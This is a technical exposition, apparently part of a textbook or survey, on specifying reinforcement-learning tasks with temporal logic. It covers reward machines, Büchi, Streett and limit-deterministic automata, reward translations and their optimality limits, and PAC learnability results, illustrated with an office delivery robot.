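Q-learning is a standard algorithm that estimates, for each state and action, the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts optimally. In the product, each estimate $\tilde q(s,u,a)$ also depends on the machine state. After a move from $(s,u)$ to $(s',u')$ with reward $r$, the update is

$$\tilde q(s,u,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\tilde q(s,u,a) + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} \tilde q(s',u',a')\Big],$$

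where $\alpha$ is a learning rate between 0 and 1, and the "max" term is zero if the episode has ended.

At each step, Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), from the 2018 paper, updates one estimate for every machine state, whereas ordinary Q-learning would update only one in total. The environment's move from $s$ to $s'$ does not depend on the machine, and the learner has access to the machine's transitions. For each $\bar u$ in $U$, it can therefore compute the reward $\delta_r(\bar u, L(s'))$ and next machine state $\delta_u(\bar u, L(s'))$ that would have resulted if the machine had been in $\bar u$, and it uses them to update the estimate for $\bar u$.

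In this example, $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and all estimates start at zero. The robot steps onto desk B's square without having visited A. The estimate for $u_0$ stays at zero, but the estimate for $u_1$ rises to 0.5, because a robot with a parcel would have earned a reward of 1. When the robot later steps onto the square from which it made that move, the corresponding estimate for $u_1$ rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. The table now contains the end of a route to B before the robot has picked up a parcel. The same method works across tasks. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe three office tasks whose machines have 4, 4 and 5 states, so each step updates 13 sets of estimates.

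With a table of estimates, the algorithm converges to an optimal policy in the limit if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, rewards are bounded, and the learning rates have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. The proof reuses the one for ordinary Q-learning, since each computed experience occurs with the same probability $P(s,a,s')$ as a real one. The theorem does not cover neural networks. An optimal policy here is one that maximizes expected discounted reward, and the theorem does not establish whether it also meets a given specification.

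Toro Icarte and colleagues compare QRM with a hierarchical learner that trains a separate policy for each transition of the machine. In their example, an agent has to fetch coffee and bring it to an office. The policy for "get coffee" goes to the nearest coffee machine, even if using another would make the whole trip shorter, so the hierarchical learner can settle on a worse solution. QRM avoids this because its estimates for the first stage include the value of later stages.

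In *LTL and Beyond*, Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019) add reward shaping, which gives the agent extra rewards without changing which policies are optimal. They compute a value $v(u)$ for each machine state, as if the agent could choose the labels itself, and set $\Phi(u) = -v(u)$. Each transition from $u$ to $u'$ then earns an extra $\gamma\Phi(u') - \Phi(u)$. In experiments with 30 runs per environment, shaping sped up learning in two grid worlds but not in a continuous environment, the only one where the agent used neural networks.

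Individual shaped rewards can be misleading if read as a specification. When $\gamma = 0.9$, the delivery machine has $v(u_0) = 0.9$, $v(u_1) = 1$ and a value of zero in both terminal states. After shaping, a robot that delivers the parcel receives a reward of 2, but one that falls down the stairs with it still receives 1, as if the fall had some value. Waiting also earns a small positive reward at every step. Shaping adds exactly 0.9 to the expected return of every policy from the start, so the ranking of policies is unchanged.

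### From formulas to reward machines

Camacho and colleagues also translate formulas into reward machines automatically. Their starting point is a list of pairs $(r_1 : \varphi_1), \dots, (r_n : \varphi_n)$, each promising reward $r_i$ whenever the trace so far satisfies $\varphi_i$. The formulas may be in LTLf, which has the syntax of LTL but describes finite traces, or in any other language whose formulas define regular languages, such as regular expressions. (A regular language is a set of finite sequences that a finite automaton can recognise.) The translation has two stages:

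1. Turn each formula $\varphi_i$ into a deterministic finite automaton with $m_i$ states.
2. Run all the automata in parallel. A state of the reward machine is a list of one state from each automaton, and each transition pays the sum of those $r_i$ whose automaton has just entered an accepting state.

The resulting machine has at most $m_1 \times \dots \times m_n$ states. It gives a reward at every step where a formula is true, not only the first. For "eventually at desk B", a robot that has reached B once collects the reward at every later step. In a coffee task, Camacho and colleagues add a clause to the formula so that the agent cannot receive the reward twice.

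Finite automata also handle the safety and guarantee properties of ordinary LTL, but not "deliver again and again", because no finite trace is enough to confirm or refute it. Reading the formula $\mathbf{GF}\,\text{delivery}$ as LTLf doesn't help, because this changes its meaning. At the last position of a finite trace, "eventually a delivery" can only mean a delivery at that position, so the whole formula is true exactly when the episode ends with a delivery. The formula $\mathbf{FG}\,\text{delivery}$ is equivalent to it on finite traces, although the two are very different on infinite traces.

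### Büchi automata and the problem of guessing

An infinite trace has no last state at which an automaton could accept, so a Büchi automaton accepts a trace if its run visits an accepting state infinitely often. Two states are enough for $\mathbf{GF}\,\text{delivery}$. The automaton moves to the accepting state on every label that contains a delivery and to the non-accepting state on all other labels.

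Deterministic Büchi automata cannot recognise every LTL requirement. For example, none recognises $\mathbf{FG}\,\text{parked}$, "the robot eventually stays parked forever". If one did, it would accept every trace that ends with "parked" forever, so after any finite prefix, enough "parked" steps would bring it to an accepting state. A trace could then repeat "parked" until the automaton visits an accepting state, insert one "not parked", and continue this pattern forever. The automaton would accept this trace because it visits accepting states infinitely often, but the trace violates the requirement because the robot leaves its parking place infinitely often.

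A nondeterministic Büchi automaton avoids this by allowing several transitions on the same label. It accepts a trace if at least one sequence of choices visits accepting states infinitely often. For the parking requirement, it can stay in a waiting state and at some point move to an accepting "committed" state, where every later label must be "parked". But in an MDP, the right choice may depend on random events that have not happened yet.

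Limit-deterministic Büchi automata restrict where nondeterministic choices can occur. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines them by splitting the states into an initial part and a final part. All accepting transitions lie in the final part, no transition leaves it, and each of its states has at most one transition per label. The parking automaton has this form. These automata are as expressive as general nondeterministic Büchi automata. In many versions, the jump into the final part is an ε-transition, which reads no label. In the product MDP, as *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) describes, an ε-transition becomes an extra action that changes only the automaton's state. The robot's policy then includes the decision to commit to staying parked.

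This form alone does not make an automaton safe to use, as *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (2019) warns. For example, every trace satisfies the requirement "at the next step, desk A either has an open request or has none". An automaton could guess which case will hold and accept if the next label confirms the guess. One of the two guesses is right for every trace, so the automaton recognises the requirement correctly. In the product, however, the robot must guess before it sees the label. If a request is open with probability one half, the highest satisfaction probability in the product is one half, when the true value is 1. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* therefore uses only "suitable" automata, for which optimal control of the product also maximises the true probability.

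### Strong fairness as a Streett pair

Streett automata can be deterministic and still cover every LTL formula, because their acceptance condition is richer. The condition is a list of pairs $(R_1, G_1), \dots, (R_k, G_k)$ of sets of transitions. A run is accepting if, for every $i$,

$$\text{the run uses } R_i \text{ infinitely often} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the run uses } G_i \text{ infinitely often}.$$

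Strong fairness has this form. For desk B, let $R$ contain all transitions whose label includes a request from B, and let $G$ contain those whose label includes a delivery to B. The pair $(R, G)$ expresses $\mathbf{GF}\,r_B \rightarrow \mathbf{GF}\,d_B$. A Büchi condition is the special case in which $R$ contains every transition. If $G$ is empty, the pair requires that transitions in $R$ eventually stop occurring. A Streett automaton expresses the parking requirement this way.

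One automaton with two states, "upstairs" and "fallen", can express all three of the manager's requirements. The first label that contains "stairs" moves the automaton from "upstairs" to "fallen", where it remains. The automaton needs four pairs: one for each desk, one that requires infinitely many deliveries, and one with an empty $G$ that rejects every run that stays in "fallen". Its product with the office has at most 480 states.

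Many learning methods require a Büchi condition, but converting a Streett automaton into a Büchi automaton can make it exponentially larger. One construction guesses which of the $G_i$ will recur forever, then checks that $R_i$ eventually stops for every other pair. With strong fairness for 20 desks, there are $2^{20}$ possible guesses, over a million. *Alternating Good-for-MDP Automata* (2022) reports that exponential growth is unavoidable for nondeterministic Büchi automata. Rabin automata, whose acceptance condition is the negation of a Streett condition, can be converted without this growth. For Streett automata, the paper avoids it by using alternating automata, a more general type in which a run can branch and every branch must succeed.

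### Rewards without an acceptance condition

A reward machine outputs rewards but has no condition that classifies an infinite run as accepted or rejected. The total reward cannot replace such a condition for a requirement like $\mathbf{GF}\,\text{delivery}$.

Suppose a reward machine that never terminates gives a reward of 1 per delivery, with $\gamma = 0.99$. One robot delivers every 10 steps for 500 steps and then stops forever. Another delivers every 100 steps without end. The first has a discounted return of about 9.4, and the second about 0.58. A Büchi automaton for "deliver again and again" accepts only the second robot's run, even though its return is lower.

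*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that for some environments and requirements, no ordinary reward function works, even when long-run average reward replaces discounted reward. It uses reward machines instead. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (2023) combines rewards and an acceptance condition for infinite runs in a single machine.

### How the sizes multiply

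The number of states in the product is the number of environment states times the number of automaton states, and the automaton can be far larger than the formula. "Visit each of $n$ desks at least once, in any order" is a short formula, but its automaton must record which desks the robot has visited, which takes $2^n$ states, or 1,048,576 for 20 desks. With an environment of 1,000 states, the product has about a billion. QRM makes better use of each experience, but it would have to perform about a million updates per step.

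In the worst case, the growth from an LTLf formula to a deterministic finite automaton is doubly exponential, meaning roughly $2^{2^n}$ states for a formula of length $n$. A requirement that shows how this happens is "the last label of the episode has occurred before", where labels consist of $n$ facts. With $p_1, \dots, p_n$ for the facts and "last" for the final position, the formula is

$$\mathbf{F}\Big(\neg\text{last} \wedge \bigwedge_{i=1}^{n} \big(p_i \leftrightarrow \mathbf{F}(\text{last} \wedge p_i)\big)\Big).$$

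Its length grows in proportion to $n$. But the episode could end at any step, so the automaton must record the set of labels seen so far. There are $2^n$ labels and therefore $2^{2^n}$ sets of labels, so five facts require more than four billion states.

According to *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*, translating LTL into a deterministic Rabin automaton has the same doubly exponential worst case, so the paper uses limit-deterministic automata instead. Requirements like the manager's produce small automata, and Camacho and colleagues report that existing translation tools work well in practice. An engineer should still check the automaton's size before training, since even a simple-looking formula can produce an automaton too large to store.

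### What a finite machine cannot count

No finite automaton can specify certain tasks. Suppose the robot may collect any number $N$ of parcels at A and must then make exactly $N$ deliveries to B, and suppose a reward machine with $m$ states rewards this task correctly. The $m+1$ pickup counts 0, 1, 2, …, $m$ lead to at most $m$ different states, so two different counts $i$ and $j$ lead to the same state. From that state, the machine responds to deliveries in the same way whether the robot collected $i$ parcels or $j$. If it gives the reward for $i$ deliveries after $i$ pickups, it also gives the reward for $i$ deliveries after $j$ pickups, when the task required $j$ deliveries.

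The impossibility disappears if $N$ is bounded. If the robot's tray holds at most $k$ parcels, a machine with about $2k$ states can count up and then back down. For a physical robot, the practical problem is therefore the machine's size and the work of writing it.

### Machines with more memory

Bester and colleagues proposed counting reward automata, which add counters to reward machines. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) compares them with pushdown reward machines. Two counters are enough to simulate any computer program, so no algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it can ever give a reward. The product of the machine and the environment also grows with the largest values the counters reach.

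Varricchione and colleagues instead add a stack, a memory in which the machine can read and remove only the item on top. A stack is less powerful than two counters, but it is enough for the parcel-counting task and for tasks that reverse a sequence, such as finding a treasure in a maze and returning by the same path. A state of the product now includes the whole stack, so the product can be infinite. If the machine adds one of four directions to the stack at each step, there are more than a trillion possible stacks after only 20 steps.

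Their remedy is to give the policy only the top $k$ items of the stack. In the maze, the top item is enough, because it determines the next move back. Agents with this restricted view learned the task in mazes of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 squares, while agents given the full stack learned it only in the smallest. In other tasks, hiding the lower items may reduce the policy's reward. Varricchione and colleagues give a test for whether it does, but the test works only if the stack's height is limited in advance.

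Donnelly and colleagues use the Runtime Monitoring Language, which engineers developed to check running systems. Its specifications can store values in variables and compare them later. Suppose the robot must do one thing if it has seen fewer than $M$ requests and another otherwise. A standard reward machine needs about $M$ branches for this, but a specification in the monitoring language has the same length for every $M$. The product must still distinguish the stored values, so the shorter specification does not make it smaller. If there are infinitely many possible values, the convergence theorem for tabular learning no longer applies. In their experiments, Donnelly and colleagues kept the number of monitor states finite, with counts of at most 10.

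*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) uses monitors with stored values to measure the degree to which a trace satisfies an LTLf formula, from 0 to 1, so that the agent receives feedback before it completes the task. "Always" takes the minimum over time and "eventually" the maximum, and registers hold these running values. The number of monitor states grows only linearly with the size of the formula. However, the product defined in the paper pairs the environment with the monitor's states and leaves out the registers. A reward that depends on a running minimum still depends on history unless the state includes that minimum, so a product with Markovian rewards would be larger.

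### Machines with richer labels

Two proposals from 2026 keep the machine's memory finite but change the inputs it accepts. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) labels transitions with formulas about the raw state, such as "the $x$ coordinate is between 3 and 4". This removes the need to write a separate labelling function for each environment, but the formulas must belong to a logic with decidable satisfiability. The formulas leaving each machine state must also select exactly one next state for every possible input. Krug and Neider prove that their version of QRM converges under the same conditions as Q-learning. The machine will still fail to detect falls if an engineer gives the wrong coordinates for the stairwell.

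First-order logic also allows statements such as "some parcel on the tray weighs more than 10 kilos". Ardon and colleagues proposed First-Order Reward Machines in 2025. According to Krug and Neider, these machines can express conditions about whole sets of objects and often need fewer states. They still need a labelling function, and Ardon and colleagues tested them only in small, discrete environments.

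*Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) starts from a temporal logic whose basic statements are first-order formulas about numbers, strings or database entries. The full logic is undecidable: no algorithm can determine for every formula whether any trace satisfies it. The paper therefore removes the operators that compare a variable's value now with its value at the next step, so formulas can no longer express "the battery level never rises". If the underlying theory, such as real arithmetic, is decidable, the restricted logic is decidable too. Each first-order statement is then replaced with a single letter, and the result is translated into an ordinary finite automaton. During training, an automatic solver acts as the labelling function by determining at every step which letters are true. Because the automaton is still finite, it cannot match an unlimited number of pickups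 with the same number of deliveries.

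## When maximising reward satisfies the specification

A robot must reach a goal without touching the stairs, and it has two routes. The short route takes 2 steps, but with probability 0.1 the robot falls down the stairs on the way. The safe route takes 14 steps and never fails. The satisfaction probability is therefore 0.9 for the short route and 1 for the safe one. Suppose the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. Since a reward $n$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^n$, the two routes are worth

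$$\text{short: } 0.9\,\gamma^2, \qquad \text{safe: } \gamma^{14}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, the short route is worth about 0.882 and the safe route about 0.869. A learner that maximises this reward will take the short route and fall in one run out of ten. More training would not help, because the reward ranks the routes in the wrong order.

Maximising discounted reward favours the longer, safer route only when $\gamma^{12} > 0.9$, which means $\gamma$ above about 0.9913. In general, if the short route fails with probability $p$ and saves $d$ steps, the threshold is $(1-p)^{1/d}$. It rises to 0.9992 if the risk of a fall is 0.01 instead of 0.1, and to 0.9978 if the short route saves 48 steps instead of 12. An engineer who doesn't know $p$ and $d$ can't tell whether a given discount factor is high enough, and reinforcement learning is mostly for environments where they are unknown.

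Penalising falls can correct the ranking, but the right penalty also depends on the environment. A penalty of 0.2 would be enough here. If the short route were the only one, however, a penalty above 9 would make staying at home the best policy, with satisfaction probability 0 instead of 0.9.

### No discount factor works for every environment

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) defines an optimality-preserving translation as a procedure that takes the states, actions, labels and specification, but not the transition probabilities, and outputs a reward. For any transition probabilities, every policy that maximises this reward must also maximise the probability of satisfying the specification.

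They prove that no such translation to discounted rewards exists, even for the simple requirement "eventually reach the goal". In a rough version of the argument, the robot chooses between two doors. The first leads straight to the goal. The second leads to a lobby, where at each step a lift arrives with probability $q$ and takes the robot to the goal. If $q = 0$, only the first door leads to the goal, so a valid reward must give it the higher return by some margin. If $q$ is instead positive but tiny, the lift eventually comes with probability 1, but so late that discounting erases almost everything that follows. Under the same reward and discount factor, the second door's return therefore barely changes. If the first door now also has a very small chance of leading to a dead end, it still has the higher return, but the second door is more likely to satisfy the requirement.

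The proof covers rewards that depend on the entire history, so a larger reward machine would not help. A similar argument works for safety requirements.

### Rewarding the acceptance condition directly

According to *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, the first attempt to learn such requirements without a model came from Sadigh and colleagues in 2014. They used a deterministic Rabin automaton, whose acceptance condition is a list of pairs $(B_i, G_i)$ of sets of transitions. A run is accepting if, for at least one pair, it uses $B_i$ only finitely often and $G_i$ infinitely often. Each pair gives its own reward function on the product MDP:

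$$\rho_i(e) = \begin{cases} -R_- & \text{if } e \in B_i,\\ R_+ & \text{if } e \in G_i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Sadigh and colleagues claimed that if some policy satisfies the requirement with probability 1, then for at least one pair, every reward-maximising policy does too, provided the discount factor is close enough to 1 and the ratio $R_-/R_+$ is large enough. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* refutes the claim with two counterexamples.

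In the first example, the robot starts at the top left of a two-by-two grid, with chargers at the top right and bottom left and the stairwell at the bottom right. It must eventually rest at one charger forever and never enter the stairwell. "Rest" keeps it in place. "Go" moves it to the other square in its row with probability $p$, and otherwise to the other square in its column. Going once and then resting forever always succeeds, because the first move always ends at a charger. But each Rabin pair gives a positive reward at only one charger. A learner rewarded only at the top-right charger will leave the bottom-left one to try to reach it, and that move ends in the stairwell with probability $p$. When $p = 1/2$, the optimal policy for either reward satisfies the requirement with probability only 2/3.

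The second counterexample has a single pair with an empty $B$, so the choice of pair no longer matters. The reward still fails because it depends on how often accepting transitions occur. Consider one policy that is certain to make an accepting transition every ten steps, and another that, with probability one half, makes one at every step and otherwise never makes any. The second policy has the higher average reward per step, 0.5 compared with 0.1, but it satisfies the specification with probability 0.5, while the first does so with probability 1. Raising the discount factor towards 1 does not help, because the discounted ranking then approaches the ranking by average reward.

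### A small chance of stopping at each accepting transition

The same paper repairs the reward by making the number of accepting transitions matter only when it is finite:

1. Translate the specification into a suitable limit-deterministic Büchi automaton and form its product with the environment.
2. Add one new state, the sink, which a run can never leave.
3. Choose a number $\zeta$ between 0 and 1. Redirect every accepting transition to the sink with probability $1-\zeta$, and multiply the probabilities of its original destinations by $\zeta$.
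4. Give a reward only in the sink, so that the value of a policy is its probability of reaching the sink.

A training program can implement the third step by tossing a biased coin after each accepting transition, so it does not need to know any transition probabilities. A run avoids the sink through $k$ accepting transitions with probability $\zeta^k$. If accepting transitions continue forever, this probability tends to zero, so the run reaches the sink with probability 1. The objective is now reachability, which ordinary learning algorithms can handle.

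Some runs that violate the specification also reach the sink, because the coin may come up early. Let $a$ be a policy's satisfaction probability in the product, and let $p(\zeta)$ be its probability of reaching the sink. Let $f$ be the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles into a set of states that it never leaves. Then

$$a \;\le\; p(\zeta) \;\le\; a + (1-\zeta)\,f.$$

The policy that crosses the landing on every delivery satisfies the requirement "deliver again and again" with probability 0, but it makes 999 deliveries on average before it falls. With $\zeta = 0.99$, it therefore reaches the sink with probability 0.909. The corridor policy still ranks higher because it reaches the sink with probability 1.

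The main theorem states that, for a finite MDP, there is a threshold $\zeta' < 1$ such that for every $\zeta > \zeta'$, a policy that maximises the probability of reaching the sink also maximises the satisfaction probability. In a finite product, the proof need only consider policies that always take the same action in the same state, of which there are finitely many. The satisfaction probabilities of the best policy and the best suboptimal one therefore differ by a positive gap $\delta$, and $f$ has a largest value $f_{\max}$. If $(1-\zeta')f_{\max} < \delta$, random jumps to the sink can't make a suboptimal policy more likely to reach it than an optimal one. With infinitely many states, the gap may shrink to zero or $f$ may grow without limit, and then the proof no longer applies.

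If some policy satisfies the specification with probability 1, every value of $\zeta$ works, because a policy that is certain to reach the sink is also certain to satisfy the specification. Otherwise $\zeta$ must exceed a threshold. Suppose the corridor has a door that traps the robot forever with probability 0.1 on first use and is harmless afterwards. The corridor policy then satisfies the specification and reaches the sink with probability 0.9. At $\zeta = 0.99$ it scores less than the landing policy, which scores 0.909 although it is certain to fall eventually. At $\zeta = 0.999$ the landing policy's score drops to about 0.5, so the corridor policy scores higher. The threshold depends on the transition probabilities, so an engineer who doesn't know them can only choose a high value, with no guarantee that it is high enough.

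The experiments covered 21 small models with 3 to 122 states, and a model checker with full access to each model confirmed the satisfaction probabilities the learner had found. One model shows why a high $\zeta$ can be useful even where the theorem permits any value. The agent chooses between two chains of states. One has accepting transitions throughout except at its end, and the other has them only at its end. With a low $\zeta$, Q-learning rated the two choices as practically equal after 20,000 episodes of 80 steps, so the resulting policy randomised between them and satisfied the specification with probability 0.5. As $\zeta$ approached 1, the satisfaction probability jumped to 1.

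### Discounting only at accepting transitions

A value of $\zeta$ close to 1 makes rewards rare. At $\zeta = 0.999$, the robot makes 1,000 deliveries on average before it reaches the sink, and an episode of 500 steps with 40 deliveries reaches it only about 4% of the time. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, point out that this delay forces the learner to use long episodes, and they replace the sink with a form of discounting. Instead of tossing the coin, the program can give a reward of $1-\zeta$ at every accepting transition and multiply all later rewards by $\zeta$. The value of each policy stays the same, but the learner gets a reward as soon as it makes an accepting transition. Steps without an accepting transition are not discounted, so the 12 extra steps of the safe route no longer reduce its value.

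Bozkurt and colleagues (2020) use two discount factors, $\gamma_1 < \gamma_2 < 1$. As Alur and colleagues describe the scheme, accepting states give a reward of $1-\gamma_1$ and apply the discount $\gamma_1$, while all other states give no reward and apply $\gamma_2$. For a run that visits an accepting state every $d$ steps, starting at once, the return is

$$\frac{1-\gamma_1}{1-\gamma_1\gamma_2^{\,d-1}}.$$

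If both factors are 0.99, a robot that delivers every 13 steps has a return of 0.082 and one that delivers every 100 steps has 0.016, although both satisfy "deliver again and again". With $\gamma_1 = 0.99$ and $\gamma_2 = 0.99999$, their returns are 0.988 and 0.911. As $\gamma_2$ approaches 1, both returns tend to 1, so the frequency of deliveries stops mattering. Keeping $\gamma_2$ below 1 helps because standard convergence proofs rely on discounting to shrink the learner's errors at every update. Alur and colleagues show that such a scheme can work with a learner that has only one discount factor, if the program ends the run at random in the states that need heavier discounting. As with the sink, the scheme preserves optimality only if the factors are close enough to 1, and how close depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

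*Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* uses a method called logically constrained reinforcement learning, which is based on a generalised Büchi automaton. This automaton has several accepting sets, and a run must visit each of them infinitely often. One set could represent deliveries to desk A and another deliveries to desk B. The program tracks the automaton's state as the agent moves instead of building the whole product. The method can set the discount to a constant $\eta < 1$ in states with a positive reward and to 1 elsewhere. It doesn't need to know the transition probabilities in advance, and it also applies to continuous states and actions. Its demonstrations include the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which is notoriously hard for reinforcement learning.

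The paper guarantees a policy with the highest satisfaction probability only under certain assumptions, and it treats the discount as a parameter the engineer has to tune. If a single state provides all the rewards, the return is proportional to the probability of reaching the sink with $\zeta = \eta$. With $\eta = 0.99$, the learner would then choose the landing over the corridor with the trapping door, just as it did with the sink.

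### Long-run average rewards

Another approach is to replace the discounted sum with the average reward per step over an infinite run:

$$\liminf_{N\to\infty} \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} r_t\Big].$$

A finite delay has no effect on this average. If a reward machine gives a reward of 1 at every step after the robot has reached the goal, the expected average reward is exactly 0.9 for the short route and 1 for the safe route, however long they are. For a safety requirement, the machine gives a reward of 1 at every step until the first violation. Alur and colleagues conclude that reachability and safety both have optimality-preserving translations to average reward.

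They also prove that, for "infinitely often", no reward machine that reads only labels can ensure in every environment that maximising average reward maximises the probability of satisfaction. To rank simple cases correctly, the machine must give more reward per step on a loop where every step is a delivery than on a loop without deliveries. Because a finite machine has only finitely many loops, this difference is at least some fixed margin. A run with endless but very rare deliveries spends nearly all its time on a delivery-free loop, so its average reward can be arbitrarily close to that loop's. Now let the robot choose between such a run and an action that leads to constant deliveries with probability slightly below 1 and to a dead end otherwise. The second choice has the higher average reward but the lower satisfaction probability.

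Alur and colleagues left open whether a reward machine tailored to the environment's states and actions could do better. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* constructs one for every omega-regular property. The construction uses end components of the product, which are sets of states, with certain permitted actions in each, where the agent can stay forever and get from any state to any other. It uses only accepting end components with exactly one permitted action per state. The machine gives a reward of 1 for each step in which the agent is inside such a component and takes the permitted action. If the agent deviates, it receives no further reward. An agent that keeps taking the permitted actions visits every state of the component infinitely often with probability 1, so the run is accepting. Permitting only one action per state prevents the robot from collecting rewards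 while it waits beside a desk that it could serve but never does.

This version requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. Without that knowledge, the machine records every transition seen, works out the components from them, and gives the agent a fresh start whenever a new transition appears. The translation then needs only the states, actions, labels and automaton, but the machine can become exponentially large. For a product with 480 states, five actions and two outcomes per action, there are $2^{4800}$ possible records.

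Policies that maximise average reward are hard to learn. The paper's algorithm solves a sequence of discounted problems, with discount factor $1-1/k$ and permitted error $1/k$ in round $k$. Round $k$ fails with probability at most $1/k^2$. These bounds have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail and the policies are optimal from some round on. In the two-route example, with a reward of 1 per step after reaching the goal, every successful round from $k = 115$ onwards chooses the safe route. But someone who doesn't know the risk and the lengths of the routes cannot tell when the algorithm has reached that round.

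*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* uses a more direct learning method, but under stronger assumptions. The agent learns in a single endless run, without being reset to an initial state. The method covers absolute liveness properties, whose truth does not change when we add a finite beginning to a trace. "Deliver again and again" is such a property, but "never enter the stairwell" is not. The environment must be communicating, meaning that from every state some policy can reach every other state. An absolute liveness property then has an optimal satisfaction probability of either 0 or 1. The paper also allows states that the agent eventually leaves for good under every policy. The office with the open stairwell fails even this weaker condition, because a robot that has fallen can't get back up.

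Even if the environment is communicating, its product with the automaton may not be. In a limit-deterministic automaton, for example, the jump into the final part is irreversible. The paper therefore constructs a reward machine that keeps the product communicating. The agent then learns with differential Q-learning, which estimates the best achievable average reward and compares each reward with this estimate. The method can also handle a second objective, such as saving energy, by maximising its average among the policies that satisfy the specification with the highest probability. In the paper's experiments, the method converged reliably in endless runs where earlier methods failed.

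### Near-optimal policies

A learner usually stops at a policy that is only close to optimal, so a translation should also guarantee that a policy with near-maximum reward has a near-maximum satisfaction probability. The general average-reward translation guarantees this. Under its reward machine, a policy's average reward never exceeds its satisfaction probability, and the two have the same maximum. A policy whose average reward is within 0.01 of the maximum therefore has a satisfaction probability within 0.01 of the maximum.

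For discounted rewards, Alur and colleagues show that no single translation can achieve this for safety requirements, even one that can add states and coin tosses. This is because discounted returns change only slightly when transition probabilities change slightly, whereas the best policy for a safety requirement can change completely. Suppose the robot stands on a ledge. At each step it can wait, or it can jump and fall for certain. If waiting is perfectly safe, waiting forever satisfies the requirement with probability 1. Now suppose that waiting leads to a fall with probability $\delta$ per step, and that the jump lands the robot in permanent safety with probability $\delta$. However small $\delta$ is, waiting forever now ends in a fall with probability 1, so the best policy is to jump. In the original environment, that policy is certain to fail. If a translation preserved near-optimality,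 the safety requirement would have the same stability as discounted rewards, and this example shows that it does not. Average rewards also lack that stability, so the general average-reward translation does not contradict the theorem.

### From optimal policies to trained ones

These theorems all apply to policies that are optimal or whose distance from the optimum is known, but training rarely produces such a policy. The convergence theorem for Q-learning holds only in the limit and applies only to the tabular version. No algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy for every safety requirement after a number of samples that doesn't depend on the transition probabilities. A learner in the two-route example may still take the short route because training stopped early, even if the translation is correct, $\zeta$ is high enough and the average score is good.

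These translations maximise the satisfaction probability, but even a provably optimal policy may not reach the probability that the specification requires. In one 16-state model from the sink experiments, no policy could reach the goal with a probability above about 0.823, so the optimal policy would violate a specification that requires 0.99.

*Deductive Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Infinite Horizon Tasks* (Wang and Zhu) makes the same criticism of methods that train on rewards derived from temporal logic, which is that they do not formally guarantee that the resulting agent satisfies the specification. Such rewards also make training harder, because success or failure depends on the whole run and the learner has to work out which actions caused it. The learner's estimate of the satisfaction probability cannot supply the missing guarantee, because a value function counts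 as a proof only if it meets certain conditions in every relevant state. Any guarantee about the deployed robot has to come from an analysis of the policy it learned.

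## What cannot be learned with a guarantee from finite data

An engineer might still hope for a guarantee about the training procedure itself, one that fixes in advance how much data is enough. The standard form of such a guarantee is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The engineer chooses a tolerated error $\varepsilon$ and a tolerated failure probability $\delta$. The algorithm draws $N$ transitions from the environment and returns a policy $\hat\pi$. It is a PAC algorithm for a specification $\varphi$ if, in every environment,

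$$\Pr\Big[\Pr{}^{\hat\pi}(\varphi) \;\ge\; \sup_\pi \Pr{}^{\pi}(\varphi) - \varepsilon\Big] \;\ge\; 1-\delta.$$

The inner probabilities are over the runs of a policy, and the outer one is over the random samples the learner draws. $N$ may depend on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$, the specification and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because the learner doesn't know them. PAC algorithms exist for discounted rewards and for rewards summed over a fixed number of steps, but not for any of the office manager's three requirements.

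### A one-in-a-million fall

The robot is on the landing and can hold its position either by locking its wheels or by balancing with its motors. One method is perfectly safe and the other sends the robot down the stairs with probability $p$ at each step, but nobody knows which is which. The requirement is $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{stairs}$.

Let $p$ be one in a million. As with the repeated landing crossings earlier, the chance of surviving $n$ steps of the risky action is $(1-p)^n$, so using it forever has satisfaction probability 0. With the safe action it is 1. To have a 95% chance of seeing the risky action fail at least once, the engineer needs

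$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx 3.0 \text{ million}$$

trials of it, or about five weeks at one trial per second. Testing only one of the two actions is enough, because the engineer can keep it if it survives and switch to the other if it fails. But only someone who knows $p$ can choose this number in advance. If $p$ is one in a billion, 3 million trials reveal a fall with probability 0.3%, and the two satisfaction probabilities are still 0 and 1. For any fixed budget, a small enough $p$ makes the data almost certainly useless.

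The problem disappears when the horizon is only 1,000 steps. If $p$ is one in a million, the risky action keeps the robot upstairs that long with probability 0.999, so either choice is within 0.01 of the best. With a finite horizon, a fall too rare to appear in a large enough sample is also too rare to affect the result much.

### The theorem of Yang, Littman and Carbin

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL formula has a PAC algorithm if and only if it is finitary, meaning that for some fixed $H$ the first $H$ labels of a trace always determine whether the trace satisfies it. "No stairs during the first 500 steps" is finitary. "Always answer a request from B within ten steps" is not, even though it contains a deadline, because "always" has no end.

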